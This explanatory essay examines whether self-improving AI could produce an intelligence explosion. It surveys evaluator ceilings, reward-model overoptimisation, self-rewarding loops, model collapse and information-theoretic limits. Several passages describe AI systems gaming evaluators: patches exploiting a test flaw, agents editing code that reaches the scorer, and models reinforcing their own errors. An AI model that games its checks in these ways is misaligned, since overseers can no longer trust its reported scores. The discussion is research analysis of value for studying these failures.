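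Bottlenecks are another reason. If a process has ten equally long steps and engineers make nine of them instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. There are also physical limits, such as how much heat a chip can withstand.

Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's Turing example. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that high returns last. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Thorstad suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was, but that none of them would have designed the same machines. This is a serious problem for the proportionality thesis, because its main evidence is this single case.

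Another of Thorstad's arguments is less convincing. It holds that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than its inputs, because exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, among other measures. But chess and Go ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already warned that the argument from self-improvement can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

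Thorstad also challenged defenders to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR now provides one by estimating the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person. Clark's figures rise from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. This answers the challenge, but the resources behind AI also grew quickly, so it doesn't show that performance would keep growing this way without that increase in resources.

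The objection succeeds against the view that an intelligence explosion is the default outcome, but it is much weaker against claims of a shorter or slower process. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that a short period of rapid, dangerous improvement is credible.

### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets out three possible futures, and they correspond quite closely to different combinations of the premises.

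In the first case, the trend stalls. More computing power and data might not produce the judgment that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one, or the supply of chips and electricity might run short. Premise 3 or premise 5 would then be false, or people would still be needed for the work described in premise 1. Anthropic considers this unlikely because progress has not yet slowed on any capability it measures. It expects major changes even if the trend does stall, because an existing model, Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in important software in the first weeks it was used to look for them.

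In the second future, AI does most of the development work, but people still choose the research directions and judge the results. Efficiency gains compound, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The steps that haven't sped up, such as human review, limit the overall pace. Anthropic thinks the evidence points towards this future. This future could still lead to superintelligence without an autonomous loop.

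In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, and people mainly oversee and verify the work. Anthropic calls this plausible and expects the skills involved to carry over to the rest of science, as premise 4 requires. It is least certain whether such systems would stay under control, since small flaws in one model could grow as it builds the next.

Even this future might not include an intelligence explosion, because Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend on how much computing power is available and how quickly the systems find more efficient ways to use it.

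## Whether the evaluator sets a ceiling

More computing power lets a self-improving system try more changes, but it still needs an evaluator to pick out the good ones. The system keeps the changes that score higher, so once a higher score no longer means better work, further search raises the score without improving the work. Alex Iacob, a PhD student who works on self-improving agents, says in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that such an agent can only get "as good as the test that scores it".

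An evaluator can limit an agent's improvement if its tests are too easy. Once every version of the agent passes every test, the scores no longer distinguish them. An evaluator can also limit improvement by making mistakes, because a search for high scores will find work that was wrongly scored high as well as work that is good. If either problem is unavoidable outside programming and mathematics, premise 4 of the argument for superintelligence is doubtful, because gains on checkable tasks would not spread to other tasks.

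### Picking the best of many by a noisy score

Suppose a coding agent writes many candidate patches and keeps the one with the highest score. The real quality of the patches follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The score is the real quality plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. The expected quality of a patch with a given score is then:

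expected quality = 50 + (score − 50) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Both variances are 100, so on average half of any lead in the score is luck. A patch that scores 80 has an expected quality of 65.

The next case adds a rare flaw in the tests. One patch in 1,000, whether good or bad, happens to exploit it and gets 200 points. The table gives the expected real quality of the winning patch.

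| Candidates | Perfect evaluator | Random error | Random error and the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.4 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 67.7 | 66.0 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 72.9 | 58.4 |
| 10,000 | 88.5 | 77.2 | 50.0 |

Random error alone makes the search less efficient, but more candidates always help. The agent needs more than 1,000 candidates to match the quality it would get from 100 with a perfect evaluator. With the rare flaw, quality rises, peaks and then falls back to 50, the quality of a patch picked at random, as the number of candidates grows. Among 10,000 candidates, at least one almost certainly exploits the flaw, and such a candidate always gets the highest score.

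The flaw is also hard to notice in advance. A developer who checked 300 patches by hand would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no exploit. An evaluator that works well for a weak system that makes a few attempts can therefore fail for a stronger one that makes thousands.

### What happened to reward models

Developers met this problem early, when they began scoring a language model's answers with a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose labels they treated as correct. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, used them to pick the best of n answers, and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

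The gold score first rose and then fell. It followed this curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at d = α/β. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but the curve had the same shape.

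Gao, Schulman and Hilton also point out that random, bell-shaped error could not have produced a fall, so their reward models must have had some other kind of flaw, as in the last column of the table. In their experiments, a larger language model gained less from the same reward model than a smaller one did. If this applies to self-evolving systems too, a fixed evaluator becomes less useful as the system gets better.

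A newer result relates the ceiling to how much the evaluator has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider an evaluator that has seen M comparisons between pairs of answers, and prove that:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the amount of optimisation, measured by how far the new behaviour departs from the old. σ is the spread in the quality of answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit, and more comparisons raise it only very slowly. To double the limit, the number of comparisons must be raised to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights, a curve of this form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

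So the ceiling can be raised, but doing so becomes very resource-intensive. The proof assumes that somebody chose the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers were good, so a loop that keeps collecting new verdicts on its own best answers might do better.

### A ranking of evaluators

Not all evaluators are as easy to fool as a reward model. Chen and colleagues rank them by how far one can trust them:

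| Evaluator | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers and other formal verifiers | They cover only what somebody can state formally | Lean, which checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Running the work: tests, compilers, benchmarks | Work can pass and still be wrong | The Python interpreter in Absolute Zero |
| Learned judges | Their own competence limits them, and a system can learn to please them | Reward models |
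| Self-assessment: confidence, agreement between attempts | It is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game | Majority voting in R-Zero |

In the papers Chen and colleagues surveyed, systems with more trustworthy evaluators generally improved more. AlphaEvolve, for example, relies on the two most trustworthy types. Chen and colleagues call this "a qualitative pattern", not a measured law. They also note that less trustworthy types of evaluator cover more tasks. A model can state its confidence about anything, including an essay that a proof checker couldn't judge.

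In a September 2026 survey, *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues classified 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69 per cent improve against something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. They also searched 22 fields for working improvement loops and found 55. All but two used tests, exact answers, simulations or attempts to reproduce a known result. The exceptions were a loop in robotics and a narrow one in law that classifies criminal charges.

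Models do about as well on exam-style questions in economics, law, history and philosophy as in many fields where self-improvement has worked, so gaps in knowledge don't seem to explain the difference between fields. Tan, Sun and colleagues found fewer self-improvement loops in fields that are harder to check, even after allowing for these exam scores (a partial correlation of −0.67 across 17 fields). However, they counted the loops researchers had built and didn't measure how far those loops got. A cheap automatic check also lowers the cost of research, so some of the pattern may be due to convenience.

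### When a model checks itself

The lowest-ranked evaluator is the model's own opinion. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) revise their own answers ten times. The 144 runs covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. The model worked alone in half of the runs and received one outside check in the third round of the others, such as a calculation or the verification of a fact.

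Without an outside check, the share of the text that the models changed per round fell by 55 per cent, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. Accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly, so the models weren't settling on better answers. In runs with an outside check, the amount of change was 28 per cent higher right after the check than before it.

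The rebound doesn't establish that the answers improved, because DeVilling measured how much the text changed, and a model with new information will naturally rewrite more. The models were also small and are now old. The stronger evidence is the first part, in which repeated self-criticism changed the wording without making the answers more accurate.

If the model also trains on its own opinion, the results can be worse than stagnation. Some methods reward a model for answers it is confident about, and *DE-Venus* (2026), which describes a training framework with several such rewards, warns that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, worked out why. In the R-Zero example, majority voting rewarded the wrong answer, 42, instead of the right one, 45. If seven of ten attempts give 42, two give 45 and one gives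 50, nine of the ten rewards are wrong: seven undeserved and two withheld. In general, when the majority is mistaken:

share of wrong rewards = p_m + p_t

Here p_m is the share of attempts that give the majority answer, and p_t is the share that give the true answer. If a less confident model answered 42 only four times and still gave the true answer twice, it would get six wrong rewards. Training reinforces a mistake more strongly when the model is more certain of it.

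They then trained a small model on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted rewards. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, and existing self-rewarding methods increasingly rewarded wrong answers as training went on. They propose having several different models vote, since different models are less likely to be confidently wrong about the same thing. This improved results by 6.2 per cent over the best earlier self-rewarding method and came within 3.6 per cent of training with true answers. Self-assessment therefore works poorly partly because the same model produces and judges the work, and using several different models as judges can reduce that part of the problem.

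Agents that edit their own code can also raise their scores without improving their work if some of that code affects what reaches the evaluator. Designers can block agents' access to the scoring code, but this doesn't fix flaws in the evaluator itself.

### Improving the evaluator along with the agent

If a fixed evaluator is the problem, one could try improving the evaluator too. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, the RQGM, that does this. Its name refers to the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place, an image biologists use for species that evolve against each other. The RQGM takes its search method from the Huxley-Gödel Machine and its editable meta agent from the hyperagents. Each program in its archive contains agents that do tasks, agents that evaluate the results and a meta agent that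 can edit them all.

If the evaluator changed all the time, nobody could compare one agent's score with another's. The RQGM therefore divides the search into periods called epochs:

1. One evaluator stays frozen for the whole epoch and scores every task agent.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, such as papers that people accepted or rejected.
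3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it does better on the anchor.
4. The system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, and it scores old agents again when the search returns to them.

The third step uses a cautious estimate of accuracy. If an evaluator gets S examples right and F wrong, its estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a value that its true accuracy probably exceeds. An evaluator that got 8 of 10 right has an estimate of 0.53, while one that got 70 of 100 right has about 0.62 and so ranks higher. The fourth step proved essential, because a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents when the researchers kept the old scores.

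One experiment compared the RQGM with a similar search whose evaluators never changed. Both searches used the model GPT-6 Astra and real tests on DeepSWE, a set of difficult coding tasks, but the RQGM also developed a code reviewer that graded each patch. At the same cost, the two searches performed about equally well. After that, the search with fixed evaluators found no better agent, while the RQGM continued to improve. The RQGM's best agent passed 82.1 per cent of tasks it had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0 per cent for the best agent from the other search.

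Scientific papers have no test suite to score them. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the papers by the best RQGM writer and 21.8 per cent of those by the writer from the fixed search. But the reviewers disagreed widely, individually accepting 5, 40, 86 and 31 per cent of the RQGM writer's papers. No people read the papers. One of the four reviewers came from the RQGM itself, although the other three also favoured the RQGM writer.

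The gain on olympiad proofs was small. The best RQGM prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the RQGM's own grader on the panel, the two were practically tied, at 4.03 and 4.08 respectively. The human-designed system also produced more proofs that earned full marks.

The RQGM can also train evaluators on their predecessors' mistakes. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The RQGM used the AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted as test cases, and the next reviewers scored points for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates. It was 80 per cent accurate on the human-labelled papers, somewhat less than the more lenient reviewer.

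This answers the objection that a fixed test becomes too easy. It is a weaker answer to the objection that evaluators make mistakes, because the anchor stays fixed and may contain mistakes of its own. Iacob and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within η of an evaluator's true score on the anchor, a replacement can lower that score by at most 2η. The guarantee covers agreement with the anchor, not the quality of the papers or proofs. If conference reviewers tend to overlook a certain type of error, evaluators that match their decisions will probably overlook it too.

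Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge in a July 2026 post about the system that the anchor stops the evaluators from drifting but also limits them to what the known examples can measure. They want to add richer goals, such as the test cases from old mistakes, and use the anchor only as a safeguard, but so far they have tried this only in short runs. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the RQGM lies between bounded and open-ended improvement, since it changes its criteria but still has a fixed external standard.

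### A metric that stopped tracking the target

A system might also detect that its evaluator has gone wrong. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from Amazon, in which a system post-trained Nemotron, an open model with 30 billion weights, for a public competition on logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents changed the training data or settings, ran the training and tested the result. Another agent read their reports and decided what the next round should explore. People prepared the starting code but did not intervene after that.

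The system had an internal test, which it could use freely, and the competition's public leaderboard, which measured what it was supposed to improve:

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents found a way to do much better on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's weakest area. The internal score rose by nine points and the leaderboard score by one. The agents also tried giving these puzzles less weight, which lowered the internal score on them but not the leaderboard score. For the fourth round, the system instead looked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. The final model came 8th of about 4,000 entries, one point behind the best human entry.

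Chen and colleagues regard this as the first sign from practice that a loop might escape a corrupted evaluator. It's impressive research behaviour, and what one would hope for from a human team. But the system could detect the problem only because it had a second, better measure to compare with the first. People had also decided in advance which measure to trust, and the agents worked under fixed instructions to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and any gap between the scores as a warning.

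If the leaderboard had been misleading too, nothing in the loop would have revealed it. The gain from the change of strategy was also just one point, in a single campaign that nobody has repeated. Still, the case suggests that a system may not need a perfect evaluator for every step. Most of the time it can use a flawed evaluator that takes fewer resources to run, if it occasionally checks that evaluator against something better.

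### How far a strong verifier can carry a system

The best general reply to the objection is that an evaluator doesn't have to be as capable as the system it evaluates, because judging is often easier than producing. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, but confirming the answer takes only one multiplication, 89 by 97. Similarly, plenty of people who can't write a good joke can recognise one.

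A reliable verifier can turn a very rare success into a dependable one. Suppose a system finds a correct proof of a theorem once in a million attempts. This ability is useless by itself, because nobody would know which attempt was correct. A proof checker can identify the correct one, so three million attempts give a 95 per cent chance of a verified proof. The system can then train on that proof and may need fewer attempts at the next theorem. In this way it can become far more reliable than it was at first, without a teacher who knows the answers.

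The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far too long for any mathematician to read in a day, but proof checkers could process it, so nobody had to take Claude's reasoning on trust. Chen and colleagues observe that a system with such a verifier can continue indefinitely without accepting a false improvement. In formal mathematics, then, the quality of the proofs is limited by what the system can find and how much computing it can use, and hardly by the evaluator.

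However, the verifier only confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still had to decide that the statement was worth proving and check that the formal version meant the same as the original. Judging work also isn't always easier than producing it. It may be easier to write a plausible plan for an experiment than to spot the flaw that makes the experiment useless, and a system that improves itself by doing research has to spot such flaws constantly.

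### Judging research proposals

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones. They collected papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and reduced each to a proposal with a hypothesis and planned experiments but no results. They kept 1,099 proposals on which reviewers had largely agreed, rating the methods of 641 as sound and those of 458 as weak. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged each proposal.

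With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8 per cent of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0 per cent of the weak ones. With a strict prompt to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 19.9 per cent of the weak proposals, but also only 36.2 per cent of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve models with the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal with the strict one.

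If an automated laboratory screened 100 sound and 100 weak proposals at these average rates, the ordinary prompt would approve 92 sound and 74 weak ones. About 55 per cent of the approved projects would then be sound, compared with 50 per cent under random selection. The strict prompt would raise that share to 64 per cent but reject 64 of the sound proposals.

The original reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, so their ratings may reflect things that no one could judge from a proposal. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8 per cent of the proposals these researchers judged weak. Larger models weren't reliably better. In one model family, the version with 35 billion weights rejected fewer weak proposals than the version with 2 billion.

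The models did catch obvious flaws in method, however, and the ones they missed were subtler. When the researchers changed 100 sound proposals so that the experiments plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77 per cent to 1 per cent. The benchmark doesn't establish how well people would do at the same task, and stronger models have appeared since. It is evidence that this kind of judgment lagged behind coding and mathematics in early 2026, but not that it will continue to do so.

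### Thinking of the question

Even a perfect score on SoundnessBench would cover only part of what people mean by research taste. The benchmark supplies the proposals, but a researcher also has to think of them and notice when a question is no longer important. Chen and colleagues argue that judging a given direction is a form of verification, so better evaluators could in principle solve that problem. Coming up with directions is a separate problem that comes first, because an evaluator can only rank the candidates it receives.

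A loop could therefore have an honest and accurate evaluator and still spend years on something pointless, which Chen and colleagues call "frame lock-in". The Amazon system, for example, re-examined its internal metric but had no way to assess whether logic puzzles were worth the computing time. Anthropic's comparison of models' and researchers' next steps has a similar limit, since it concerned choices within projects that people had already started.

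Accumulated experience can make the problem worse. In one study that Chen and colleagues summarise, agents with records of earlier failed attempts made faster progress on open-ended tasks, but the records could keep a capable agent from trying a different approach.

AI might still learn to choose good questions. Human researchers learned to do so from teachers, from colleagues and from seeing which projects led somewhere. A self-improving system would find this feedback hard to use because it arrives late and is difficult to turn into a score. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring how often a system abandons a line of work while its score is still rising and later events prove the decision right. They also propose giving systems deliberately outdated goals and recording whether the systems notice. As of July 2026, they knew of no benchmark that did this, but they thought one could already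 be built.

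## Whether a system can learn without new information from outside

An evaluator picks the best of the candidates a system produces, but doesn't supply the knowledge used to produce them. If a model learns only from its own output, it isn't obvious where any new ability could come from. Some theorists conclude that a model trained in this kind of loop must stagnate or decay, and others that it could keep improving almost without limit. Their results describe different loops, so they disagree less than it seems.

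### How rare cases disappear

Model collapse is a decline that can occur when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. According to Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the model first loses rare cases, and later its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

Suppose 1 per cent of the bugs in a collection involve time zones. A model learns the exact share of each type of bug and then writes 100 new bug reports at random, in those proportions. The chance that none involves time zones is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The next model trains only on these 100 reports. If time-zone bugs are missing, it gives them a probability of zero, and no later model can produce them. If they appear twice, the next model starts from a share of 2 per cent and the random sampling repeats.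 After ten generations, the chance that time-zone bugs have disappeared is more than 80 per cent.

Each model in this example copies its data perfectly, so the loss comes from sampling alone. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, calculate how fast variety shrinks. Let V be the probability that two randomly chosen reports are of different types, and N the number of reports in each generation. Then, on average:

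V in the next generation = (1 − 1/N) × V

V halves in 69 generations with 100 reports and in about 690,000 with a million. So for a model that writes a lot of text, sampling alone does little damage per generation, except to very rare cases. But real models also make mistakes in learning, and Shumailov and colleagues argue that these can compound across generations.

The researchers tested this with a language model of 125 million weights, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model generated continuations of the training passages, and the next generation was trained on those continuations. Later generations performed worse on real Wikipedia text. They produced more of the text to which the first model gave a high probability, but also some text it would never have produced. By the fifth generation, a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers led to text about something that had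 100 translations. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in every round, performance declined only slightly.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally discard their old data. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose from one generation to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous training data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Training on a larger set of purely synthetic stories slowed the rise in error but didn't prevent it.

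GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so human authorship wasn't essential. The benefit came from a fixed source that the loop couldn't overwrite.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If the first generation's error is 1, the later errors are roughly:

| Training data for each generation | Error after 10 generations | Long-run error |
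|---|---|---|
| The last model's output, in the same amount each time | 10 | Grows in proportion to the number of generations |
| The last model's output, in steadily larger amounts | 2.9 | Keeps growing, but more and more slowly |
| The original data and all earlier output | 1.55 | Never more than about 1.64 |

In the last row, generation i adds only 1/i² to the error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65.

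The result was weaker for a model that generates pictures of faces. Its error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces lost details such as glasses. Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic and describe collapse as highly sensitive to even tiny shares of synthetic data. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded, but a bounded error can still be large. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

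Learning from generated data does not always lead to decay. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a mathematical model of simple neural networks in which successive generations can settle on a stable, structured dataset.

None of these loops has an evaluator that keeps good output and discards bad, so the results don't carry over directly to systems such as STaR or Absolute Zero, which filter or score what the model writes.

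### Why imitation has no direction

Avoiding decay is not the same as improving. Suppose a model whose output has the distribution Q trains a successor, R, to predict its text. Zenil and colleagues split the successor's average loss into two parts:

loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the text, which training can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor differs from the original. It is zero only when they are identical, so the best successor under this objective is an exact copy. Sampling errors will make a real successor slightly different, but there is no reason to expect it to be better.

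Something similar happens when models revise text without outside help. Chen and colleagues summarise a study of literary translation in which revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than accuracy, and moved the text towards the reviser's own habits instead of correcting the draft's errors.

To see how much outside information would keep a loop on course, Zenil and colleagues mix a fixed outside distribution P into every generation:

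Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Each update multiplies the model's remaining error by 1 − αₜ, where αₜ is the outside share in generation t. According to the paper, the share can shrink towards zero as long as the sum of all the shares is infinite, so it doesn't have to stay above a fixed minimum.

For example, if the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a hundredth of the original error is left after 99 updates, and the error keeps falling towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the error never falls below half its original size. Accumulated data roughly follow the first pattern, since the original data make up a half, then a third, then a quarter of the training set. The match isn't exact because accumulation reuses the same examples, while this model draws on P itself.

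With finite samples, random noise must also stay small compared with the correction. Zenil and colleagues show that it is enough for the number of outside examples per generation to keep growing, even while their share falls.

This calculation is seriously limited as a model of self-improvement because the system can at best match P. If P is human writing, a perfectly grounded loop will imitate human writing perfectly, but going beyond that requires an evaluator that scores some outputs above others.

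### What processing cannot add

Zenil and colleagues also rely on an older theorem, the data-processing inequality:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

M is an unknown fact about the world, D is the system's data, B is its background knowledge, and Y is anything the system computes from D and B. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem holds for any method of computing Y that has no access to M except through D and B.

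Suppose one of a customer's eight computers is faulty, each equally likely, and the bug reports rule out four of them. The reports then provide one of the three bits needed to identify the faulty computer. An agent may have to think hard to work out what the reports imply, but even a superintelligence could not tell which of the remaining four is faulty without new information, such as a log file.

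### New skill without new data

The inequality limits what a system can know about the world, but not how well it uses what it has. Suppose now that the fault is in one of eight files on the agent's own disk. The disk contains all three bits from the start, but the agent doesn't have them until it looks. Zenil and colleagues give a formula for what it has learned, on average, after inspecting b of n places:

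information found = log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

After four of the eight files, the agent has on average two of the three bits. It gained them purely by using computing time, and nothing on the disk has changed.

The rules of noughts and crosses determine the best move in every position, and a computer can find it by playing through every possible game. The rules of chess also determine the best moves, but chess has too many possible games for any computer to play through. AlphaZero learned to play chess well by playing against itself and training on who won. It needed no human games because the rules already determined which moves were good. It could not have learned which opening a particular opponent likes in this way, because the rules don't determine that.

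This may seem to conflict with information theory, since a short program can contain the rules of chess and the whole training method, while the resulting network takes up megabytes. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain that the standard measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, the rules and a list of perfect moves are the same thing. Finzi and colleagues therefore define "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Within a time limit T, they look for the program P that minimises:

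length of P + expected number of bits needed to encode the data using P

Epiplexity is the length of the program that gives an observer with limited computing power the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and the data encoded with it. The length of the encoded data measures what still looks random to that observer. Unlike the standard measures of information, both quantities can increase when a computer only processes existing data.

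But not all computation gives a model much to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the results of three simple rules, each of which repeatedly updates a row of 64 black or white cells. All three rules took the same amount of computing. One produced a periodic pattern that the model learned almost at once. Another produced results that looked completely random, and the model learned nothing. Only the third gave the model more to learn as training continued. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model picks up, not whether that structure is useful for a given task.

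### Schaul's closed system

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, makes the case for closed loops. Schaul imagines a system with no inputs or outputs that contains a learning agent. An observer outside judges the agent's performance but can't pass anything back. The agent can still master any desired ability, Schaul argues, under three conditions:

- **Feedback:** the system's internal feedback is informative and continues to match what the observer wants.
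- **Coverage:** the agent's experience is broad enough.
- **Scale:** the agent has enough capacity and computing resources.

The example is a search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The system contains the proof checker Lean, a list of theorems and conjectures, and an agent that earns a point for each new proof of a statement on the list. The agent can also state its own lemmas, or intermediate results, and reuse them. As these accumulate, it can prove harder statements, until it eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of November 2026 didn't come from a closed system like this, because a mathematician guided the search and Claude had learned from human writing.

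Feedback doesn't guarantee coverage, because a checker that recognises every correct proof can't help an agent that never writes one. Schaul expects that it may be very difficult to keep a language model's output from narrowing over time, which is also the danger in model collapse.

Schaul admits that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, and that no current method of training language models provides good enough feedback for a closed system in general. Human preferences come from outside the system, and an agent can exploit a reward model trained on them. Schaul proposes that the agent play many "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and score. No single score then has to capture everything the observer wants. A "meta-critic" only has to decide, after the agent has played a game for a while, whether it was worth playing.

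That is probably easier than judging every sentence, but the meta-critic still needs a standard for what counts as worthwhile. *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2025) describes a game in which players take turns asking and answering questions and are rewarded for coherence and originality, but a false argument can have both qualities.

Schaul disagrees with Zenil and colleagues mostly about what to call closed, not about whether such a system can improve. Schaul's system receives no new observations, but people supplied its proof checker and list of theorems. Zenil and colleagues don't count such a system as closed, because the checker can reject the model's work however confident the model is. They say the same of self-play, where the rules determine who won.

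### Explanations that a computer can run

Zenil and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion would need what they call "symbolic model synthesis". In this process, a system builds explicit models, such as programs or equations, of how its data arose and tests what they imply. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, it might write a program that lists the even numbers. The program predicts that 10 comes next, which the system can check. Many other programs also fit the first four numbers, so the system needs the test to help rule out wrong ones.

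In one experiment, a system had to identify hidden programs from the zeros and ones they produced. There were 48 targets from a collection of 11,250 programs, and the system started with eight digits of each target's output. It then added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds:

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy in predicting the next 64 digits | Targets identified |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
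| The true value at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true value where the leading candidates disagreed most | 100% | 100% |

In all three versions, the program the system chose fit all the evidence it had accepted, so a system in the first row would have had no internal sign that it was failing. The benefit of true answers is unsurprising, though, and the system also had a great advantage because it could rely on the right program being in the collection.

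Agents that write and run code already seem to do a lot of symbolic model synthesis. To test whether a bug comes from a time-zone error, for example, an agent can write a short program that should reproduce the bug, run it, and revise its theory if the bug doesn't appear. Zenil and colleagues define symbolic model synthesis by what a system does, so a neural network that does it reliably qualifies. They write that Fable and Astra, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, incorporate model synthesis, which makes them better, "though still limited", candidates. They claim in their subtitle that the singularity is not near without symbolic model synthesis. If current models already have some of it, the need for it is only a weak reason to think that the singularity is far away.

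The independent test is the harder requirement to meet. Running a program shows what a theory implies, which is often enough of a test in software, but in biology somebody still has to measure whether cells behave as the program predicts.

### When self-modification outruns the data

Even with outside data, a system can change itself faster than the data can justify. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can switch between the classes once, and each extra degree allows one more switch. With degree 9, the agent can fit any labels on ten numbers, even random ones. If it raises the degree whenever that improves the fit, it may end up with a perfect score on those ten numbers that is no evidence it will classify an eleventh correctly.

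The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. Wang, Dorchen and Jin apply it to all the rules that an agent could reach by modifying itself. They prove that a standard guarantee of learning survives if and only if this whole set has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, with enough examples, the agent will very probably come close to the best rule available to it, whatever the data are like. If K is the VC dimension and m the number of examples, the difference between measured and true error is at most about:

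c × √((K + ln(1/δ)) / m)

Here c is a constant and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Ten times the flexibility therefore requires roughly ten times as many examples.

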